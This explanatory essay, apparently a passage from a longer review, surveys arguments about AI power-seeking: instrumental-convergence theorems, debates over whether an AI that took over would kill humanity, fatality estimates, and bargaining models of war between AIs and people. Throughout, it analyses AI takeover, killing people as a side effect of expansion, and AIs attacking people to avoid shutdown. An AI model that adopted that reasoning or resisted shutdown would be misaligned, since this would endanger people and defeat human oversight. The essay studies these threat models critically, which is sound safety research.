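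The second reply seems better. An AI that wants paperclips has no reason to care whether it is counting white sheep or black ones, since neither state contains any paperclips. If Dreamland's eight states always have the same reward, they count as one outcome, which is best one time in three, as shutdown was. The outside world contains many outcomes that differ in things a goal might be about, such as the number of paperclips or the temperature of the oceans.

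This reply saves the conclusion, but it requires deciding which differences between outcomes a goal is likely to depend on, and that takes information about goals. The theorem was attractive because it seemed to avoid assumptions about goals. Dreamland shows that the model's division of the world into states already contained them.

### What swapped goals say about an actual agent

Thorstad's remaining objection is that an agent acts on the goal it has, not on rearranged versions of it. If shutdown gets the highest reward, the agent shuts down, no matter how many rearrangements of its goal would keep it running. The number of such rearrangements is evidence about the agent only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of those other goals.

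Thorstad gives the example of helping an old lady across the street. Suppose he values helping her at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. There are 24 ways to assign these four values to the four acts, and in 18 of them a crime has the highest value. Adding more possible crimes would raise that proportion, but it would not make Thorstad any more likely to have been a criminal, because the values he got from his upbringing were not assigned at random.

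AI developers do not choose reward functions by shuffling numbers either. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, but add that it may still be hard to specify a reward that gives no incentive for harmful power-seeking. The best defence of the theorems' relevance is that developers cannot fully check which goal a system has learned. In the previous section's example, trainers rewarded an agent for opening chests and it learned to collect keys. If training can produce many unintended goals, and most of them favour staying in operation, the theorems' count of such goals is some reason for concern.

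But neither theorem shows how likely training is to miss the intended goal, or in which directions. An agent could learn a slightly wrong version of that goal and still be willing to shut down. The theorems give reason to worry if an AI's goals are largely a matter of luck. Thorstad doubts this would be true of a system capable of moral learning that has had reasonably well-chosen training.

### Resources, and agents that are not optimal

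Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares published an earlier model in 2016 that deals with resources directly. In it, the world is divided into regions, and an agent decides at each step how to spend its resources across them. If the agent doesn't care what happens in a region, it has a reason to strip that region whenever doing so yields more resources than it uses. For example, if stripping a region takes 3 units and yields 5, the agent gains 2 units to spend on the regions it does care about. If stripping took 6 units, the agent would leave the region alone.

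This comes closer to the worry about people than a theorem about shutdown does, because people might live in the stripped region. It also makes the assumption of indifference easier to see, since an agent that cared about those people would weigh the harm to them against the 2 units. Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, points out that the model has particular rules for how regions change and how spending produces new resources. That limits how well it can support broad claims.

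The 2021 results are also limited to agents that always act optimally, which trained systems rarely do. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) replace this assumption with a much broader one. They call a way of making decisions "retargetable" if changing its settings can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. The settings might be a reward function or just a number.

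Suppose that swapping values around turns each setting that leads an agent to shut down into n other settings that lead it to stay on, with no setting counted twice. Then at least n times as many settings favour staying on as shutting down. In the smallest case n is 2, which again gives shutdown one setting in three. This shows that having more ways to redirect an agent makes the tendency stronger, which the earlier paper had left as an open question.

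Retargetability covers some very simple decision-makers. For example, a program that reads a number from 1 to 6 and ends the game only if the number is 1 counts as tending to seek power, because five of the six numbers keep it in the game. Even a program that picks among the final outcomes at random meets the definition. Neither program would do anything to stop someone from unplugging it. The theorem applies this broadly because it concerns which outcomes come about, and doesn't require the decision-maker to want them or overcome resistance.

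Turner and Tadepalli argue that better training makes the tendency stronger, using the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* as an example. An older learning method called DQN could not find its way out of the game's first room, so changing which items it received rewards for could not send it elsewhere. A method that explores well can go wherever the reward is, and there are far more possible game screens outside the first room than inside it. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that stronger training methods are generally more retargetable, and that powerful enough training would therefore, for most reward settings, produce agents that seek power in the real world.

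The paper describes part of this argument as speculation. It assumes that different rewards would give an advanced agent different internal goals. The paper notes that the result need not be worrying if the AI shares human interests or if its training cannot be redirected in this way.

Turner has since expressed doubts about applying the 2021 results to trained systems, and has called optimal policies a misleading way to think about alignment. His paper with Tadepalli uses "reward function" loosely to describe a trained agent's goals, which they acknowledge in a footnote. In a 2022 essay, he argued that reward changes the network during training but does not ensure that the agent will seek reward afterwards. If he is right, counting reward functions is not the same as counting the goals agents will actually have. This objection is weaker against the paper with Tadepalli, because its method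 can count the settings of a whole training process, whatever goals result. But someone would still have to show that real training processes are retargetable towards outcomes that require power over people.

### What random desires favour

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* finds that agents with random desires are biased towards leaving less to chance and keeping their present desires, as well as towards keeping their options open.

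The bias against chance arises because averaging makes extreme results less likely. Suppose an agent can choose either of two guaranteed outcomes or a coin toss between two others. All four outcomes have independent values spread evenly between 0 and 1. The coin toss is worth the average of its two outcomes, so it is seldom very good or very bad. It is the best option about 29% of the time, compared with 35% for each guaranteed outcome. With nine guaranteed outcomes and one coin toss, the coin toss is best only about 4% of the time, compared with 10% if all ten options were equally likely to be best.

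It is hard to say whether this makes a takeover more or less likely. A takeover attempt would leave a great deal to chance, because people or other AIs might defeat it. But if it succeeded, the agent might have a more predictable world.

Suppose that tomorrow the agent will choose between two outcomes, and that their values by its present desires are independent and uniformly random between 0 and 1. If its desires stay the same, it will choose the outcome it now prefers, which is worth 2/3 on average. If unrelated desires determine the choice, the outcome is worth only 1/2 on average by its present desires. The agent would therefore give up at most 1/6 in value, on average, to keep its desires from changing.

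The smallest case above shows the bias towards keeping options open. Gallow distinguishes between a resolute agent, which picks a complete plan at the start and sticks to it, and a sophisticated one, which makes each choice as it comes. In that case, a resolute agent can plan to shut down, go on to the first outcome, or go on to the second. Two of these three plans involve going on, so if each is equally likely to be best, the agent goes on two times in three.

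Gallow therefore accepts that random goals can favour keeping options open, as the power-seeking theorems suggest, but disputes how much this matters. According to Thorstad, Gallow thinks that disempowering people might reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer agents to interact with. An agent can also be biased towards having more options without wanting as many as possible. For example, an AI might prefer a choice of ten jobs to a choice of two without wanting to control every employer.

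The strength of these biases depends on how one chooses the random desires and the options. Clark notes that Gallow disputes both their strength and the way people specify the distribution of desires. We cannot infer from random desires alone whether an AI would be likely to seek power over people.

### When options can be ranked by power

Tarsney tries to identify what is true in the claim that most goals lead to seeking power, without assuming much about the agent or its surroundings. He represents a situation as a decision tree, where some branches depend on the agent's choices and others on chance. Each strategy determines the probabilities of the possible final outcomes, and the agent chooses the strategy with the highest expected value.

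He defines a random agent by three conditions. Swapping the values a goal gives to any two outcomes must produce a goal that is just as likely. Every range of goals must be possible. The agent must also value some outcomes more than others. It chooses at random between equally good options.

In this framework, an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of lotteries. Tarsney gives four precise definitions of "wider" and proves what each implies.

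| How position A compares with position B | What a random agent does |
|---|---|
| A offers every lottery that B offers, and some others | Chooses A more often than B |
| A extends B's range of lotteries in every direction | Chooses A with probability 1 |
| A offers more than B once some outcomes change places | Chooses A at least as often as B |
| A extends B's range in every direction once some outcomes change places | Chooses A more often than B |

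To illustrate the top row, suppose position A offers an apple or a cherry and position B offers only an apple. An agent that prefers cherries chooses A, while one that prefers apples can get one at either position and tosses a coin. If both preferences are equally likely, the agent chooses A three times in four.

In the second row, A must improve the agent's prospects whatever it wants. Money, energy and computing power nearly meet this condition, because an agent can use them for almost any purpose. Tarsney's result implies that an agent will accept at least a small risk to reach a more powerful position of this kind. Suppose the agent expects a value of 0.5 where it is, 0.6 from the more powerful position, and 0 if the attempt to reach it fails. The attempt is worthwhile if the chance of failure is below one in six.

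Survival usually fits this framework too. A destroyed agent can no longer act, so it has only one lottery left. A surviving agent could normally get that same lottery by doing nothing, and it also has others. Free information also never removes an option, because the agent can ignore it.

Gallow had warned that some definitions make the value of power trivial. If power means being able to pursue your ends without drawbacks, it is obviously useful. Tarsney accepts that his proofs for the top two rows are fairly elementary, but argues that they still explain why agents would take risks for power. The more serious limitation is that real choices rarely meet the conditions in those rows, because people usually have to give up some options to gain others.

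### Which kind of power?

Tarsney also proves that no ranking of all possible positions can correctly predict which one a random agent will favour. An example with ten outcomes shows why. One position lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The other lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/4 and leave each of the others at 1/12.

An agent that values nine of ten outcomes at 1 and the other at 0 is easy to please. It prefers the power to rule out an outcome, which guarantees it a value of 1, to the power to favour one, which gives it an expected value of 11/12. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and the other nine at 0 is hard to please. It prefers the power to favour an outcome, because that gives it an expected value of 1/4, compared with 1/9 from ruling one out.

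Neither position is more powerful in a sense that predicts what both agents will do. We need to know something about an AI's goal to predict which position it would seek. The theorems were supposed to let us predict this without that information, but Tarsney shows that in many situations they cannot.

The exception is absolute power, which he defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. With it, either agent in the example could get 1, the most any position could offer. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Instrumental convergence therefore predicts an AI's behaviour better when the AI has a good chance of controlling almost everything than when it is one among many rivals, where seeking power is risky and may mean giving up other things.

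Even then, whether an agent would gamble on absolute power depends on what it already has. Suppose success is worth 1 and failure 0. Trying is worthwhile only if the chance of success is greater than the value the agent expects without trying. With a 90% chance of success, an agent should try if it otherwise expects 0.3, but not if it expects 0.95. So an AI that is doing well under human control might leave that control in place, while a much less satisfied AI with the same abilities might not.

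An AI might also have an intrinsic dislike of seizing power. Tarsney acknowledges that this would undermine his result that some choices are certain. He suggests that if we know nothing about an AI's preferences, a dislike of power is no more likely than a love of it, so agents might still choose power more often than not. But developers can train a system to accept human control, and if the training works, a dislike of seizing power is much more likely. Tarsney does not claim that real AI systems will have anything close to random goals, but he points out that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is more than enough to worry about.

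Under his definition, one agent's power need not reduce another's. He imagines friends ordering a pizza, each willing to accept any toppings the others suggest, so each has absolute power over the order. If they wanted different toppings and refused to give way, one person could be sure of getting mushrooms only if nobody else could prevent it. Likewise, an AI with absolute power over people who disagreed with it would have taken away their ability to stop it, but it could still bring about an outcome in which they survived.

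## What would it cost a powerful AI to let humanity live?

Suppose one or more AI systems have seized decisive control over the world. They could keep people alive if they wanted to. Their decision would depend on what they'd give up by doing so and whether they cared about people enough to give it up.

### Why an indifferent AI might kill everyone

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that an AI indifferent to people and all other sentient life would kill everyone for several independent reasons.

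Living things contain energy that an AI could use. Soares recalls, without having rechecked the calculation, that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area. If so, burning the whole biosphere would yield about ten days' worth of the sunlight that reaches Earth, which the Sun gives off in less than a thousandth of a second. Soares argues that an AI could take this seemingly trivial gain as well as the Sun's energy, without having to choose between them. As in his 2016 model with Benson-Tilsen, an indifferent AI would take anything that yields more than taking it uses up. The energy would also be most useful early on, because the expansion of the universe keeps carrying galaxies out of reach and an AI that starts sooner can reach more of them.

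The AI could also kill people indirectly. If it surrounded the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere), Earth would freeze.

Finally, people might build a second superintelligence to rival the first. Soares thinks it would be easier to kill people than to watch them all closely enough to prevent this. A commenter on the post disagreed, arguing that several superintelligent guards for each person would use little energy compared with the person's own body. But the guards would need that energy for as long as there were people, while killing people is done once, so an AI with no concern for them might still prefer to kill them.

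Soares's argument is convincing for an AI that is completely indifferent to humans. He acknowledges that it wouldn't apply to an AI that liked having people around, and gives the example of horses, which people still keep as companions even though cars have replaced them.

### Seventy-seven dollars' worth of sunlight

Some people who favour rapid AI development say the solar system is so big that a superintelligence would leave Earth alone. Yudkowsky responds by calculating what the AI would give up by doing so.

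Earth has a radius of about 6,400 kilometres and is about 150 million kilometres from the Sun. The share of the Sun's light that it intercepts is the area of its disc divided by the area of a sphere as wide as its orbit:

π × 6,400² / (4π × 150,000,000²) ≈ 4.5 × 10<sup>−10</sup>

An AI that left a gap in its solar collectors to let sunlight reach Earth would lose about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the energy it could collect. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, a luxury-goods billionaire with a fortune of about $170 billion, for $77, which he would refuse even though he would never miss the money.

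The comparison shows that a low price is not a reason to buy something. Arnault could easily spend $77 on a biscuit, but Yudkowsky says that whether he would depends almost entirely on whether he wanted it. If Arnault gave $77 each to causes picked at random, he would run out of money after about two billion gifts, and there are far more possible causes than that.

Yudkowsky's comparison with Arnault doesn't show that an AI would have no wish to keep people alive. It also makes refusal seem more natural than it is, because the person Arnault turns down only misses out on $77. Very few billionaires would kill a stranger to gain $77, let alone eight billion strangers. Yudkowsky could agree and explain that billionaires care at least a little about other people. So his comparison defeats the argument from the size of the solar system, but leaves open whether an AI would care about people.

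Keeping people alive might also take much less than all of Earth's sunlight. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, which comes to 800 gigawatts for all of humanity. That is about two parts in a quadrillion of the Sun's output, not counting energy lost in growing food.

Yudkowsky's argument also assumes that at least one AI would want all the sunlight it could get. He thinks it unlikely that every superintelligence would be content with less, because companies would treat an unambitious AI as a failure and build another. A contented AI might also create an ambitious one to do its work. If training gives an AI a hundred different desires, he expects that more energy would always help it satisfy at least one of them a little better.

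### The 2025 book and its critics

Yudkowsky and Soares brought these arguments to a wide audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. *IABIED Book Review* quotes their thesis that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". One chapter of the book addresses the suggestion that the universe is big enough for an AI to leave people alone. *Resources for Chapter 5*, on the book's website, adds that AI is unlikely to care about people even a little.

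The book includes a story about an AI called Sable. As The Spectator summarises it, Sable's solar cells darken the sky until crops fail, and its machines then heat the planet until the oceans boil. As in Soares's example, where people freeze, humans die as a side effect of industry.

Several reviewers thought the book claimed more than it proved. Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible*, found it less coherent than the authors' earlier writing, with premises they had not fully explained. Kraus (2025) reached a similar judgment in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* objected that the book offered a chain of thought experiments in place of evidence and defined intelligence in a way that assumed the conclusion.

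No superintelligence exists, so neither the book nor anyone else has direct evidence of how one would behave. This is a stronger objection to the authors' near-certainty than to their reasoning.

The most useful criticism comes from a reviewer who shares much of the book's alarm. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* identifies two premises that the book relies on but barely defends. The first is that nobody can soon build a superintelligence that answers questions well without also giving it long-term goals of its own. The second is that waiting for more warning signs makes no sense. The first matters a great deal here, because a system that only answered questions would have no use for the Sun. But companies are trying to build agents that pursue long projects, and the reviewer doesn't count on them stopping.

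The same reviewer agrees with the book that most things a superintelligence might do would kill people as a side effect, unless it actively wanted to protect them. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, thinks it might well want to protect people, at least a little.

### A billionth of the universe

In a comment on Soares's post, Christiano guessed that killing people would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of the resources it would eventually control.

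Most of what a powerful AI would lose by letting humanity live comes from delay. An AI that built factories as fast as it could would ruin Earth's climate. Christiano thinks this is much more likely to kill people than a Dyson sphere is. Keeping Earth livable might slow the AI down by about a month. If the AI could go on expanding for ten billion years and lost resources in proportion to any delay, a month's delay would lose it about one part in 120 billion of those resources.

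If sparing humanity would take so little of an AI's resources, a very slight preference for doing so could be enough. A trillionth of humanity's yearly income is about $100, and Christiano points out that people would give up far more than that to protect the environment, to treat fictional characters well, or to respect gods they are fairly sure don't exist. But acting on a slight preference for getting rid of people would take just as little. Christiano therefore thinks the important question is which small preferences an AI would have, and he thought Soares had not addressed it.

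Christiano's conclusion depends on measuring what the AI would give up as a share of what it has. A billionth of the reachable universe might be a galaxy with a hundred billion stars. Suppose an AI values each star it can use at 1 and the survival of humanity at 1,000. It would give up 999 stars to save people, but not a galaxy. Similarly, someone who gets $5 of enjoyment from a peach and 5 cents from an apple buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of their fruit budget on apples.

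Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied to this objection that by slight caring he means something stronger, being willing to give up a billionth of whatever one has. He thinks this is a natural way to care, since even most people who believe in maximising total welfare would refuse to kill everyone on Earth in exchange for another galaxy. That describes people fairly, but whether it would also describe an AI depends on whether the AI's concern for people grows with its resources, which we can't infer just from how small a share of them it would need to spare humanity.

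### Other ways to die in a takeover

Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%, but he thought three other causes of death were each more likely than the AI's indifference.

He thinks the most likely case is conflict between powerful AIs. A short delay hardly matters to an AI with no rival, but it can be disastrous in a war. For example, suppose two AIs have equal industrial capacity and each doubles its capacity every week. If one pauses for a week to move people to safety, it will have half as much capacity as the other, and its share of the total will fall from a half to a third. It will have lost a third of its share by protecting people, whereas with no rival it would have lost perhaps a billionth of what it has.

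People might also die because the AI taking over is too weak to spare them. It might threaten governments with mass killing to make them surrender, then carry out the threat. It might be unable to ensure that people are harmless without killing them. A much stronger AI could take control while killing fewer people, so the most dangerous time for people might be during the takeover.

The remaining cause is an odd preference. An AI might want to turn Earth in particular into a data centre, be too impatient to wait a month, or dislike people.

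Soares replied that he doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could gain a decisive lead quickly. He also said he had not thought much about what happens to people afterwards, and was not confident in ruling out a small future for them on an asteroid or in an alien zoo. He meant his post only to explain why an indifferent AI would kill people. Christiano largely accepts that explanation, so they disagree mainly about how likely an AI is to be completely indifferent.

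### Greenblatt's estimates

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Greenblatt estimated that if misaligned AIs take over, on average about half of the people alive at the time will die, and the chance of human extinction is about 25%. He counts people as dead if an AI changes them beyond recognition without their informed consent, or copies their minds into a computer when they would object on reflection. He counts the outcome as extinction only if every human is dead within 300 years because of the takeover.

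| Cause | Deaths | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% chance that a large share of people die | 15% |
| An AI wants to kill or drastically change people | 8% chance of many deaths | 4% |
| The takeover itself | About 25% of people on average, if industry has not caused extinction | 5% |

In his estimate for industry, he gives an 85% chance that AIs will have at least a small motive to keep people alive, either because they care or because someone else would reward them for it. He gives a 20% chance that a small motive would not be enough. The AIs might be impatient or locked in a race with one another, or they might never get around to it, much as large organisations neglect easy tasks that are nobody's priority. This gives 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68, or roughly a 70% chance that a small motive exists and is enough. He then raises the chance of survival slightly, because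 some AIs might care a lot more and others might not want to expand quickly.

None of these numbers is a measurement. One reader of Greenblatt's notes found his reasoning sensible but put the chance of any such motive at no more than 10–15%. If we replace 85% with 15% and change nothing else, the chance that a small motive saves people from industrial expansion falls from 68% to 12%.

In the discussion of Soares's post, Greenblatt first put the chance that a takeover kills more than 99% of people at 50%, and later lowered it to about 20%. He calls the notes low-effort and very speculative. He doubts that moderate disagreements about the numbers should change what anyone does, since people would lose control of their future either way.

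### Levin's forecast

In a response to Greenblatt, John Clark Levin thought a superintelligence would probably kill either almost everyone or almost no one. He gave a 29% chance of extinction or of a tiny remnant living in zoo-like conditions, an 8% chance that between 1% and 99% of people die, and a 63% chance that fewer than 1% do. These figures include futures in which no AI takes over. If an AI did take over, he expected about 89% of people to die.

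One of his reasons is that people who saw that the oceans were about to boil would resist desperately, and the AI would either lose or exterminate them. He also argues that hospitals, armies and power grids limit the damage from a disaster until they fail, after which deaths rise suddenly. He compares this to air accidents, most of which kill nobody, though about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

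These points apply best to a struggle whose outcome is still uncertain. Greenblatt defines a takeover as AIs gaining effectively all power. By then resistance might be hopeless, leaving an AI little reason to kill people. The comparison with aircraft is also weak, because passengers share one cabin while people are spread across continents. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's population, and the rest survived. But unlike the plague, an AI that saw the survivors as a threat might deliberately try to kill them too.

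Greenblatt prefers to compare a takeover to a coup, since coups usually kill only a small share of a country's people. But an AI with enough robots would not need living subjects, as the leaders of a coup do.

Part of the gap between Levin's 89% and Greenblatt's 50% may come from what they count as a takeover. Levin's figure can be reproduced by assuming that half of all people die on average in his 8% of middling cases, and that none of the 63% of cases with few deaths is a takeover. That gives (29 + 4) / 37, or 89%. If 20 of those 63 percentage points were takeovers in which hardly anyone died, the figure would be 33 / 57, or 58%, which is close to Greenblatt's.

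### Is slight caring a likely accident?

Soares thinks that making an AI care even a tiny bit about people, and keep caring as it becomes more capable, is "almost as hard as the entire alignment problem". Christiano thinks it could easily happen by accident.

Christiano's main evidence that AI could care a little about weaker creatures comes from humans, the only highly intelligent minds we can examine. He thinks humans would devote more than a millionth of their resources to the wishes of weaker creatures, even though evolution did not select them for kindness to animals such as cows. AI developers, by contrast, train their systems on the writing of people who are often kind, and reward the systems for behaving kindly. Christiano sees no strong reason why this should be less likely than evolution to produce some kindness.

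Yudkowsky replies that human kindness came from particular features of human history that an AI would not share. For example, our ancestors had to trade favours within their groups, and they understood other people partly by imagining being in their place. Christiano answers that a long list of separate causes makes kindness look less like a fluke, because another kind of mind could lack some of them and still have others.

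He is impressed by one opposing argument, which is that evolution shaped human motives before people were clever enough to try deliberately to spread their genes, whereas developers keep training AI systems as they become more capable. If kindness lowers a system's score often enough, training will remove it. This is a good reason to worry about an AI trained mainly to beat competitors, but a weaker one when kindness doesn't affect the score.

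Christiano also argues that an AI with many loosely connected desires is likely to have at least one that favours people. Suppose it has a thousand desires, and each independently has a 0.5% chance of including some concern for existing people. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.995<sup>1000</sup>, or about 99%. If the chance for each is one in a million, the result is only about 0.1%. Yudkowsky uses similar reasoning when he says that at least one of an AI's many desires will probably be insatiable. Both arguments are sound in form, but their conclusions depend on how common each type of desire is. Nobody knows, though it seems easier for a desire to be insatiable than to be about people.

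In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares respond to Christiano's side of the argument. They doubt that an AI would come to want things just because its training text mentions them. They also warn that a system that acts nicely 95% of the time is not necessarily 95% nice, because it might have learned something that resembles kindness only in the situations it has met so far. Even if an AI did care about humans, they think people would probably not like the result.

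### Would slight caring preserve people as they are?

Yudkowsky and Soares expect that an AI that wanted to preserve humanity would also change it, because the AI's other desires would affect what it wanted people to be like. Similarly, people who love nature might still remove the mosquitoes that kill children, if they could. Dog breeders are fond of pugs, but have bred them to have faces so flat that many of the dogs struggle to breathe.

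Even an AI that sincerely wanted "free people getting what they want" could go wrong in many ways. For example, it might grant every wish until somebody wished for humanity to be destroyed. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. It might also decide that nearly all animals count as people, and build a paradise for nematode worms because they are the most numerous.

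Christiano thinks this makes helping others sound harder than it is. If you try to help some creatures and they tell you they hate what you are doing, you can try something else. You can notice that they don't want to die without having a complete theory of what is good for them. An AI that understands language could ask people what they want. But it would also have to care more about their answers than about its own idea of an improved human being, and a general fondness for humanity would not guarantee that.

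The way an AI cares about humans therefore matters. An AI that wants the universe to contain happy humans might replace the present ones with happier ones. One that respects whoever is already there would leave them alone, even if it would never have chosen to create them. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, doubts that a superintelligence would keep this second attitude after reflection, since it might see no reason to favour existing people over better ones it could make. Many people have thought hard about that question and still believe it would be wrong to kill someone to replace them, though they might believe this because they are human.

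Soares said his exchange with Christiano had made him somewhat more inclined to think that a misaligned AI would keep people and warp them rather than kill them. His claim that slight caring is almost as hard as full alignment is therefore more plausible if caring means leaving people to live as they would choose than if it means only keeping some of them alive. An AI could keep some people alive while getting almost everything else about human values wrong.

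An AI that cared only slightly about people might preserve them in whatever way used the fewest resources. Greenblatt thinks that preserving Earth would probably use less than a billionth of an AI's resources, and that keeping people only as computer copies might use about a trillionth. An AI might also boil the oceans and house people in shelters. He doesn't expect the resources saved by copying people to matter much, because rounding them up to scan their brains would delay the AI about as long as rounding them up to shelter them. If he is wrong, people's survival could depend on whether a copy of a person is the same person, and on whether the AI asks people before copying them.

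## Would trade and bargaining serve an AI better than conflict?

An AI that doesn't already control the world would have to win a fight before it could do as it likes with people, and it might get more of what it wants by trading with them. People with different aims trade all the time. A baker wants money and a customer wants bread, and neither usually robs the other. Policing is part of the reason, but countries have no government above them, and most still trade with their neighbours far more often than they fight them.

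### Why war wastes something

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon begins by asking why wars happen when both sides know beforehand that fighting will destroy lives and property. However a war ends, both sides would have done better to agree on the same result without fighting. An explanation of a war therefore has to show why the two sides did not find a deal that both preferred, and not just that one side expected to gain more than it lost.

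In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein imagine a war between people and AIs that would destroy 20% of all resources and give each side an even chance of winning the rest. Each side could therefore expect 40% on average (0.5 × 80%). Any peaceful split that gives each side more than 40% would be better for both.

The two sides don't have to be equally strong for both to prefer a bargain to war. Suppose a war would destroy 20% of what is at stake, and the AIs had a 90% chance of winning the rest. The AIs could expect 72% of the original total from fighting and people could expect 8%, so both would do better with a deal that gave the AIs 85% and people 15%. Some such deal exists as long as war destroys something, though it can be a terrible one for the weaker side.

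### How bargains fail

Fearon sets aside wars that leaders start because they are irrational or because other people will suffer the losses. The second cause could matter in a conflict with AI because, as Salib and Goldstein point out, a company that shuts down a disobedient AI gets the benefit of replacing it, while any retaliation might fall on everyone. But Fearon argues that even rational parties who bear their own losses can fail to agree.

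Private information is one reason bargaining can fail. Suppose an AI knows it has a 50% chance of winning a war, while people think it has only a 10% chance. If war would destroy 20% of resources, the AI expects to get 40% of the original total by fighting, and people expect to get 72%. These add up to 112%, so no division can give both sides what they expect from war.

The AI could tell people how strong it is, but a weaker AI would claim the same strength to get a better deal. Proving its strength might also reduce it. For example, an AI that could shut down a power grid through an undiscovered software flaw would have to reveal the flaw, and engineers would then fix it. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, which applies the bargaining model to AIs with broadly human abilities, argues that bargaining is especially likely to fail in this way between AIs and people, because AI abilities are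 hard to measure and researchers cannot easily interpret how the systems work inside.

Bargains also fail when nobody can enforce a promise. Fearon uses this to explain preventive war, in which a declining state attacks a rising one while it still can. The rising state would promise not to exploit its future strength, but nothing would force it to keep that promise.

People and AIs could each be the declining side. Humanity may be stronger now than it will be after ten more years of AI progress, which gives people a reason to act early. An AI may also be at its strongest now if its maker plans to replace it with a better model next year. Salib and Goldstein argue that a general peace treaty would not help much, because if one side broke it and won, there would be no court left in which to sue.

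Fearon's remaining reason is that some things are hard to divide, such as the throne of Spain when two princes want it. He finds this the least convincing of the three, since states can usually compensate the loser or take turns. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that the underlying problem is that promises can't be enforced. Two sides that cannot split a prize could avoid war by tossing a coin for it, but the loser might not accept the result.

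Energy, land and computing time are easy to divide. Control over an AI's off switch is harder to divide, since people either can switch the AI off or they cannot. They could still agree to give a month's notice or to let a court decide whether to switch it off, if the AI trusted them to keep their word.

### Comparative advantage

Trade can also increase total output, even when one party is better at everything. The reason is comparative advantage, which depends on what each party gives up to do a task.

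In a made-up example, an AI can use an hour of computing time either to write programs or to direct repair robots. A human mechanic can do both jobs, but more slowly.

| | Programs per hour | Repairs per hour | What one repair displaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10 | 5 | 2 programs |
| Mechanic | 1 | 2 | Half a program |

If the AI gives the mechanic one program per repair, both gain. In an hour she does two repairs and gets two programs, twice as many as she could have written in that time. Doing those repairs itself would have taken the AI as much chip time as writing four programs, so after giving her two it is still two ahead.

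Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI whose only goal is to find prime numbers. It could maintain its own servers better than people can, but it might still hire people to do it so that it could spend more computing time on finding primes. They argue that such trade could continue however intelligent the AI became.

Yudkowsky accepts the arithmetic of comparative advantage, and has worked through a similar example with hot dogs and buns. He objects that the argument takes the workers' existence for granted, when workers need food, land and energy. Comparative advantage shows that a stronger party gains by trading with people who are already there, but not that it gains more by trading with them than by taking what they live on.

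Suppose the energy that keeps the mechanic alive for an hour could run the AI's chips for 0.6 of an hour, long enough to write six programs. Her two repairs save the AI 0.4 of an hour, or four programs. Even if she worked for nothing, the AI would be better off taking her energy, as long as it lost less than two programs' worth of work in doing so.

Salib and Goldstein say that trade with people generally becomes more valuable to an AI as the AI becomes more capable, because its time is worth more. If the AI learned to write programs ten times faster, the mechanic's repairs would indeed be worth more, saving it enough time to write 40 programs instead of four. But it could then write 60 with her energy, so she would be no safer. If it also became ten times faster at repairs, her work would again save it only enough time to write four programs, while it could still write 60 with her energy.

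They recognise this danger, and say the outcome depends on what the AI is short of. An AI short of energy would do best to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". One with energy to spare but too few chips would have no use for the mechanic's energy, and would still want her repairs. They suggest that a very capable AI might end its energy shortage by building fusion reactors. That might protect people for a while, but an AI that can build reactors can probably build chip factories too, and more chips need more electricity. An AI that wanted all the sunlight it could get would never have energy to spare.

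### Horses and land

Yudkowsky uses horses as an example of workers whom trade did not protect. Engines took over their work in the United States, as they did in Britain, and the number of American horses and mules fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million in 1960. Comparative advantage still applied in 1960, since a horse could have pulled a cart and freed a lorry for a longer journey. But land that grew oats for horses could grow crops for sale instead. Owners bred fewer horses and sent many of the old ones to slaughter.

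Unlike the horses whose owners got rid of them, people can bargain, and they could inflict losses on an AI that tried to take their land. Fearon's argument depends on those losses, which the comparison with horses leaves out. The comparison is still a good answer to the claim that comparative advantage alone will keep people alive.

Yudkowsky's other example avoids this weakness, because Native Americans did own things, trade and fight. Europeans bought furs from them for generations, but settlers who wanted the land had little use for the people living on it, and took it once they were strong enough.

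### A game between people and AIs

Salib and Goldstein analyse a conflict between people and AIs. They assume that the AIs have somewhat different goals from people, can reason about what people will do, and are moderately powerful, so they might win a war but could also lose it. Under present law, the companies that made such AIs would own them.

Each side chooses to attack or ignore the other. People attack by shutting the AIs down, retraining them or controlling them completely. AIs attack by permanently disempowering people. In the table, the AIs' score comes first.

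| | People attack | People ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000; 1,000 | 5,000; 0 |
| AIs ignore | 0; 5,000 | 3,000; 3,000 |

The AIs do better by attacking, whether or not people attack. They get a payoff of 1,000 instead of 0 if people attack, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if people don't. The same is true for people. So both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have got 3,000 each if neither had attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

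Threatening to punish the AIs would not change their choice, because they already expect people to shut them down. A right not to be deleted might help, but Salib and Goldstein think it would be unreliable. It would benefit AIs only at people's expense, so people would be tempted to repeal it.

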